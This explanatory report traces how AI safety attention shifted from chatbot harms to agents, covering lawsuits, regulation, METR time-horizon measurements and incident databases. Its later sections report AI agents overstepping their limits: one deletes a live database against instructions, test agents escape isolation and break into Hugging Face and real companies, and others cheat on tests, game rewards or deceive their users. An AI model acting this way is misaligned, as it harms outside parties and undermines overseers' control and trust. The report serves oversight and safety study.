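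Fearnley and Habli start from the common definition in safety engineering, where a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include mental wellbeing, where engineers had mostly counted only severe psychological injury. They think the technology itself was one cause, because no earlier machine could hold an intimate conversation with millions of people.

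On this definition, much of the new work on agents isn't creep, because a deleted database is property damage, which safety engineers have always counted. A chatbot that makes a lonely person lonelier is a newer kind of safety problem.

Their account suggests that new concerns added to earlier ones more than they replaced them. A wider concept of safety can also make people more exact about which harm they mean to prevent, but it causes disputes. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

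The paper uses quotations and examples to trace how the meaning of "AI safety" widened, so it can't show how much attention each meaning received. Institutions also drop topics. The British institute's 2024 description of its work included psychological effects, biased outputs and discrimination, but a year later Kyle had removed bias from its list.

### The chatbot lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged and helped him to kill himself that April. A later suit alleged that Google's Gemini had drawn a Florida man into delusions that ended in his suicide, according to Axios' *7 danger moments that show AI's darker side*. By then OpenAI faced several suits over safety and mental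 health and had added parental controls.

State governments sued OpenAI after families did. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general filed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. Among other things, they allege that it fed people's delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states. These are allegations in complaints written to win a case, but the nine states apparently still consider harmful chat outputs an unresolved problem.

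Lawsuits lag behind technology because someone has to be harmed first, and a lawyer then has to connect the harm to a company. That took about eight months in Garcia's case and four in the Raines'. Many complaints filed in 2026 will therefore concern conversations with earlier models.

Chatbot cases may also be better suited to lawsuits. They involve a grieving family, a recognisable injury and a written record of the conversation. When an agent destroys a company's files, the victim is often a business that can restore a backup or negotiate with its supplier in private. If chatbot harm is more likely to reach court, court records overstate its share of the total, and agents could do a lot of damage before it appeared in them.

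### Laws for companions, catastrophes and agents

California's governor signed a law on catastrophic risk on 29 September 2025 and one on companion chatbots two weeks later, so legislators were evidently concerned about both.

| Law or guidance | Main concern | What companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 (2025) | Catastrophes | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents |
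| California, Senate Bill 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Have a procedure for suicidal users, and remind known minors to take breaks |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation | Not sell or use such systems |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Large-scale harm, including loss of control | Assess and reduce the risks |
| Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) | Agents | Follow voluntary guidance on limits, human responsibility and technical controls |

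The two Californian laws address harms of very different scales. Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The possible causes include harmful outputs, such as expert help with weapons, and harmful actions, such as a model escaping its developer's control or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Senate Bill 243 lets one injured person sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York also requires companion apps to respond to signs of suicidal thinking.

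The European Union also regulates both. Its AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal techniques or exploits vulnerable people in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Fearnley and Habli treat the inclusion of psychological harm as evidence of vertical creep, and some scholars interpret the term as covering mental health in general. For the most capable models, the EU's code of practice names four large-scale risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

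Singapore's guidance, published in January 2026, is the only item in the table written specifically for agents. It advises companies to limit what an agent can reach, keep a person accountable for it, add technical controls and prepare the people who will use it. Much of this resembles practices OpenAI researchers proposed in 2023. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company that ignores it risks much less than one that ignores California's chatbot law. China also addressed what chatbots say. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI companions that would require a person to take over if a user threatened suicide.

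In these places, the rules that protect individuals most directly concern harmful outputs. The binding rules on loss of control mostly require companies to assess, publish and report.

### Cycles and competition

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs proposed that public interest in a problem tends to rise and fall in a regular order, whether or not anyone solves it. The "issue-attention cycle" has five stages:

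1. Pre-problem: conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery: a dramatic event makes the public anxious, and eager for a quick solution.
3. Counting the cost: people realise that a real solution would be expensive or require sacrifices.
4. Decline: they get discouraged or bored, and another problem is usually entering its second stage.
5. Post-problem: interest stays low with occasional revivals, though organisations created during the excitement often survive.

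According to the theory of the cycle, as reproduced by Thingfinder (2018), conditions are usually far worse before the public takes an interest than after. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide, illustrates the second stage with the murder of George Floyd and the photograph of a drowned refugee child. Hogwood and Peters (1985) checked the theory against the histories of American government organisations and found that official activity usually peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern.

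Concern about teenagers and companion chatbots fits the early stages of the cycle well. Researchers had written about loneliness and dependence on chatbots by 2022, but the public alarm came with the lawsuits of 2024 and 2025. California passed its law within two months of the Raine case, much as Hogwood's findings would suggest. The later stages are missing, however. State governments were still filing new cases two years after Garcia sued, so interest hadn't obviously declined. Conditions probably weren't worse before the alarm either, since far more people were exposed to chatbots by then than in 2022. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. A defender of the theory can answer that the stages vary in length and the decline is still to come, but this makes the theory very hard to test.

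In Hilgartner and Bosk's (1988) model, problems compete for scarce public attention. Each "arena", such as a newspaper, a parliament or a court, has a limited carrying capacity, and a problem needs a steady supply of drama to keep its place there. Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes a summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention with the help of activists and professionals, and most stay on the margins. Global warming, for example, drew little public attention until the heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

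On the simplest reading of this model, the break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 should have drawn attention away from chatbots, because they were dramatic and new and involved famous companies. Yet the eight states still sued that October. The model is consistent with this if each arena has its own capacity, since a newspaper editor's interest in agents doesn't take up any of a state attorney general's time.

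Chatbot harms and agents' actions competed for attention in a March 2026 Axios article listing seven AI dangers. The Gemini lawsuit, over a death linked to a chatbot, prompted the article, but five of the seven items were stories or studies about agents, including one that deleted a researcher's email. The other two were about simulated nuclear wars and toys that told children explicit things.

One list is weak evidence, and these theories can easily be made to fit whatever happened. Nisbet (2006) observed that scholars had described many such cycles but had done little to test what drives them. Competition between topics does seem to describe what happened to bias. The international report dropped its chapter on bias, and the British institute dropped the topic, while research on AI ethics was still growing. The topics that replaced it were mostly weapons, hacking and crime rather than agents.

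## When models became able to act on their own

Judging whether attention to agents came early or late requires a record of what models could do at the time. The most useful record comes from METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete. In 2023 the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error. Agents became useful for programming during 2025. They became useful for most other work later, and their performance there was still uneven in late 2026.

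### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. "Length" means the time a skilled person needs. The model itself is typically several times faster when it succeeds. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method:

1. Choose the tasks. The first version had 170, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes three seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), while another takes eight hours (make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster).
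2. Time people on them. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, whose attempts came to 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR had to rely on estimates.
3. Run the models. Each model gets tools and tries each task about eight times, and a program scores the results.
4. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

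The formula for the curve is:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms this simplifies to:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1 ÷ 2, as it should be.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on LessWrong, lists METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a β of about 0.82, which is enough to draw the rest of the curve.

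| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks can still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

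### From two seconds to twelve hours

The table's GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues. The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with 228 tasks, and the last figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra had led Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks and was working at METR by then.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
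|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
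| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or about every seven months. The 2026 revision gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A doubling time converts into a forecast like this:

later horizon = earlier horizon × 2^(days elapsed ÷ doubling time)

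Opus 4.6 came out 295 days after o3, which had a horizon of 121 minutes. The two doubling times therefore predict:

at 207 days: 121 × 2^(295 ÷ 207) ≈ 325 minutes, or 5.4 hours

at 89 days: 121 × 2^(295 ÷ 89) ≈ 1,204 minutes, or 20 hours

METR's estimate fell between the two, and its interval just about includes both. The interval is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Even so, progress surprised people who followed it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

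METR has since had to qualify its figures. In March, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake and cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

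These problems mostly affect the latest models. For dating the move towards agents, the years from 2023 to 2025 matter more, and there the series holds up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less secure, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly make them 2.3 times too high or too low. That sounds bad, but on an exponential trend it shifts the dates only modestly:

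shift in date = log₂(2.3) × doubling time ≈ 1.2 × doubling time

This comes to about three and a half months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one.

The horizons in the table probably also exaggerate the improvement from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. It found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

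### Other measures of acting

Time horizons mostly measure programming and related skills. A web agent also has to find the right button.

OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues introduced in April 2024, tests whether agents can use ordinary computer programs. People completed about 72% of its tasks, and the best model completed 12%. OpenAI reported 38% for the model behind Operator in January 2025, and Anthropic reported 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. Both companies were testing products they wanted to sell, but the steep rise in scores roughly matches the one in METR's data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to computer use and self-driving, with less detailed data. METR reported similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different time horizons at any given point.

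Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from large open-source software projects, and found a doubling time of about 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. They thought this was probably too fast, because the human time estimates for the easiest problems were too low. A commenter on tdo's post put the best score at about 75% when GPT-5 came out.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test in which agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid for. Reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

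The low starting point is surprising because METR had already measured a time horizon of more than two hours for GPT-5. The year in which agents became capable depends on the measure, and would be 2025 by METR's chart alone or 2026 by the Remote Labor Index alone.

### The AutoGPT boom

AutoGPT appeared at the end of March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4. Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub, which takes one click and doesn't require running the program. The underlying model had a time horizon of three or four minutes.

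If GPT-4's success rate fell with task length the way GPT-5's did, it would have completed a half-hour task about 15% of the time. This is a rough guess, because AutoGPT's users often wanted web research or business plans rather than well-defined software tasks. But it helps explain how agents could be famous while being nearly useless. Thousands of people tried them, so even a 15% success rate would have produced many impressive demonstrations, which people share more readily than failures.

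Kwa and colleagues at METR also studied how agents of that period failed. In 12 of the 31 unsuccessful runs they read from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failed runs, which were mostly on harder tasks, and its most common fault was giving up too early. Better scaffolding might have prevented some of the repetition, but much of the improvement came from models getting better at detecting their mistakes.

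The boom produced little safety research that anyone can trace to it. Only two agent-safety benchmarks came out in 2023. Open Philanthropy's call for agent benchmarks and OpenAI's white paper on governing agents followed at the end of the year, but the origins of both predate the boom. Excitement about AutoGPT seems to have faded as people found that it didn't work. The basic design lasted, though, and METR still tests models by connecting them to tools and running them in a loop.

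More than a year after AutoGPT, models' time horizons, the length of tasks they could complete on their own, had hardly grown. GPT-4o's was about five minutes when Microsoft and Google promoted agents in May 2024, so any safety work inspired by those announcements is some evidence that attention followed the visibility of agents rather than their abilities.

### Choosing a date

An agent is useful when it saves more trouble than it causes, and that depends on the job. A programmer can run the agent's code to see whether it works, but someone who asks an agent to book a flight may not find a mistake until they get to the airport. This is one reason to expect that programmers would adopt agents first.

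Kwa and colleagues suggest that the shortest tasks that could be worthwhile projects by themselves take about an hour, and that an eight-hour task is a valuable piece of software work. The table gives dates for these and other possible thresholds. METR hasn't published a date for the third, so the one shown is an estimate that assumes GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes kept growing at a pace between the fast and slow ones.

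| Possible threshold | When |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI let the public try computer-using agents | October 2024 to January 2025 |
| A model completes half of one-hour software tasks | February 2025 |
| A model completes 80% of one-hour software tasks | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| A model completes half of eight-hour software tasks | About February 2026 |
| OpenAI announces an automated "research intern" | September 2026 |
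| An agent matches professionals on over 40% of freelance projects | November 2026 |

These dates span two years, as long as the period from ChatGPT's release to the first public computer-using agents. Much of the safety work on agents came before the earliest date, and almost all of it came before the last. For programming, the first half of 2025 seems the most reasonable choice, since agents could then do about half of the tasks worth handing over and users could check the results. For general office work, any date before 2026 is hard to justify.

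By late 2026, people in at least some workplaces used agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. AI companies are unusually well suited to using agents, so their habits are a poor guide to how widely other businesses used them.

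### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Most jobs, by contrast, involve other people, changing circumstances and unwritten knowledge. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work.

METR's own engineers fixed problems in METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did, because they already knew the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times. A two-hour horizon therefore means roughly the amount of work a new freelancer could do in two hours, which an experienced employee might do in 20 minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

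Evidence from inside the AI companies also supports this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes where its coding agents speed up research and where they remain uneven. Udinmwen reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

Naam (2026) made the strongest version of this complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing internal data from OpenAI and Google with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. The companies' figures were 133 and 177 times shorter, or about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

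This comparison is less damning than it looks. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index of AI ability, rather than a METR measurement, and it lies well beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May. Naam also acknowledges that some real tasks may be impossible. If a tenth of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to score 80% overall. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, and Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can be trusted to do at work.

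METR's chart can show how fast models are improving even if it is a poor guide to how capable they are. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If that holds for real work, models' ability to do it will follow the same trend, some months or years behind. The November 2026 results on judgment suggest that the delay will be long for some kinds of work.

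The need for reliability adds a further delay. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones and doubled just as fast. Models would therefore need another 14 to 18 months at the original pace, or six to eight at the pace since 2024, to succeed 80% of the time on tasks where they already succeeded 50% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, so that its success rate decays like a radioactive substance. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% one, but METR measured a quarter to a sixth.

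Nobody knows when agents will reach a 99% success rate. METR doesn't report results at that level because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives tasks of about half a minute. That figure suggests how demanding 99% is, but it shouldn't be taken as a measurement.

Safety researchers had reason to worry about agents well before agents were reliable enough for most businesses to trust. A customer who hands over a password wants an agent that almost never fails, but a criminal can discard the failures and try again, at least on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. An agent that fails partway through a task can also do damage first, like the one in OpenAI's trial that sent an email to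 the wrong person.

### What companies wanted to sell

The two rival explanations for the growth of safety work on agents, models' greater ability to act and the fashion for agents, have a common cause. A company that expects to sell agents trains its models to use tools, which makes them more able to act, and then advertises them, which makes them better known. A researcher who took up agent safety in 2025 could have been responding to either change, and the date alone wouldn't show which.

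Training favoured skills that were easy to check, because companies increasingly used reinforcement learning, which works well when a program can confirm that the model's code runs or its arithmetic is right. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time companies released the first reasoning models in 2024, but warned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose results are harder to check. Programming was both easy to check and easy to sell, so the rise in programming ability was at least partly the result of companies' choices. Kwa and colleagues had expected more training for agents to steepen the trend they had measured.

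But demand alone wasn't enough to make models able to act on their own. In 2023 many people were interested in agents, but models could do very little as agents. Companies would surely like to sell models with good judgment too, but according to METR, they still couldn't in November 2026.

Apart from the AutoGPT period, the easiest way to separate the two explanations is to look at research on abilities that no customer wants, such as a model copying itself to a new server or sabotaging an employer's research. Product launches give researchers little reason to study these abilities, so work on them is better evidence of concern about the danger itself, whether that concern came from older arguments or from signs that models were gaining these abilities.

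METR's chart complicates matters further because it became famous itself. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people endlessly posting screenshots of it, and quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called it "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. METR had built the measure partly to help companies decide when they need stronger safeguards. Some people who turned to agents because models had become more capable probably learned this from seeing the chart on social media.

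## Recorded incidents involving chatbots and agents

Harm from agents began to appear regularly in the public record in 2025 and 2026, alongside continued harm from chatbots and fake media. The most alarming agent cases came to light in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. The most serious recorded harms to individual users of language models, including several deaths, still involved conversations.

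### How an incident enters a database

The AI Incident Database collects press reports of harm from AI. Members of the public can submit reports, and editors also search for cases. Each entry summarises an incident and links to the coverage. Another repository, AIAAIC, works in much the same way. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,505 entries and AIAAIC held 2,249.

An incident that nobody reports publicly will probably never enter either database, and the dates of entries can be misleading. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries added between February and April 2026. Some concern Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024, which Atherton found only by searching Balkan news sources. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page dates one of Anthropic's test incidents to 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it, but some of the incidents disclosed that day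 went back to April.

Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. More people were using AI by then and more journalists were writing about it, so the rise doesn't show that a typical use had become more dangerous.

### Words and actions in the databases

The databases' main categories don't separate what models said from what agents did, so they don't show each kind's share of incidents by year. Atherton's breakdown of the 109 entries comes closest, but it covers only three months of additions.

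| Main kind of incident | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake media used in scams | 22 | 20% |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | 15% |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 10% |
| Fake citations and other unreliable documents | 10 | 9% |
| Chatbots and AI companions | 9 | 8% |
| Agents and workflow software | 7 | 6% |
| Cybersecurity and malicious automation | 5 | 5% |
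| Everything else | 29 | 27% |

The first five rows make up 62% of the entries, and the harm in them came mainly through content that an AI system had produced. Agents account for 6% of the entries, or 11% if all the cybersecurity cases are included. Even so, Atherton noticed an increase in agent failures.

The two smaller groups also differ in severity. At least three of the nine chatbot entries concern a user's death, although the link to the chatbot is often an allegation in a lawsuit. In the seven agent entries, four agents deleted data, one was implicated in a 13-hour outage and one published an attack on a volunteer programmer. The seventh completed a task that a software project had set aside for a beginner to learn from.

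A larger study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), sorted 695 incidents from the two repositories by how much the system did without a person, and put 242 of them (35%) in the high-autonomy group. That figure is not the share of incidents in which a system's actions caused harm. The low-autonomy group includes an Amazon Alexa that recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, and the high-autonomy group includes a bot that only answered questions on Reddit.

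Wang and colleagues also checked how far the repositories agree. Of the incidents in a subset with "agent" in the title, 20 were in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, but only six were in both:

overlap = 6 ÷ (20 + 16 − 6) = 20%

Each repository was therefore missing many cases that the other had found, and both could be missing many more.

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built an incident catalogue specifically for agents and similar systems. They gathered 602 candidates from security notices, court records, the press and elsewhere, merged the duplicates and kept 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 336 of them, a generative AI system took the action.

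| How the case became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 56 | 44 |
| Failure with no attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Flaw reported by its finder | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 78 | 1 |

Overall, 24% of these records involved real harm, but this figure is almost useless for estimating the chance that an agent will cause harm. Researchers publish flaws before anyone exploits them, whereas people usually notice a failure with no attacker because something has broken. Removing the ten biggest sources raises the share involving real harm to 40%. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

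With no usable yearly count, a few dated cases have to serve.

| Date | Case | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot declares its love for a journalist | Output |
| May 2025 | A Californian teenager dies of an overdose, reportedly after seeking drug advice from ChatGPT | Output |
| July 2025 | Replit's agent deletes a live database | Action |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports that a group linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets | Action |
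| February 2026 | A coding agent publishes an attack on a volunteer after the rejection of its code | Both |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Action |

This set of incidents is hand-picked, so the proportions don't show how common each type is. The dates are more useful, because the serious agent cases start soon after models could complete about half of one-hour software tasks.

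### A deleted database

In July 2025, a company founder was using Replit's agent to write software and had told it not to change anything. The agent deleted the company's live database anyway, and the founder found out only afterward. The agent then wrote that it had acted "without permission". This case is better evidence about ordinary use than the break-ins of 2026, because nobody had attacked the agent and the data was real.

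Similar accidents followed. Wang and colleagues report that an agent built with the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. A person watching the screen could hardly have stopped it in time.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate them from the internet.

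The agents escaped by exploiting unknown flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company never planned to release. The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

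About 1,200 agents used the board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Within four hours, they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to get round a check they believed would reject their answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

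Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
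|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff decide not to stop the test |
| 11 July | Agents start running commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own models |
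| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems within days. OpenAI worked out that its models were responsible nine days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers and eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

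In all four, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection had mistakenly been left open in an outside partner's test environment.

| Model | What it did | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorised access |
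| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, in four runs | Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package on a public software site | Ran on 15 real systems and led to a break-in at a security company |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access, until it realised that the target was real and stopped |

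The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything. The first three incidents went unnoticed for up to about three months. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it in August, about seven months later. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was a simulation. But in September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

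The main evidence came from replaying parts of the Mythos 5 run with altered signs of whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

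### Other agent cases

Axios reported in August that Meta had also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's security tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not result from a connection left open by mistake.

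Less dramatic cases are more common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and showed some deception. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch every case.

METR took 24 of the cases from public documents and believes most of them happened in real use. These 24 cases may therefore be a better guide than the break-ins to what agents do in everyday work.

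### Before and after July 2026

Companies and researchers were already working on the problem before the Hugging Face incident. A 2025 risk report from Anthropic dealt only with harm from models' autonomous actions. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those built by outside partners.

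| Who | Under way before July | New after the disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work | The same monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools |
| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Automatic blocking of attempts to escape a test, and stricter practices for outside testers |
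| METR | A catalogue of agents that knowingly exceeded their instructions | Investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| State officials | Laws on reporting catastrophic incidents | A subpoena from Alabama and requests to preserve documents |

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's new rules require staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff let the test continue. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that an exercise is solvable before they run it, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it.

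Outside scrutiny also grew, though it began on a small scale. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR was initially for eight weeks and gave METR access to staff and a wide range of transcripts.

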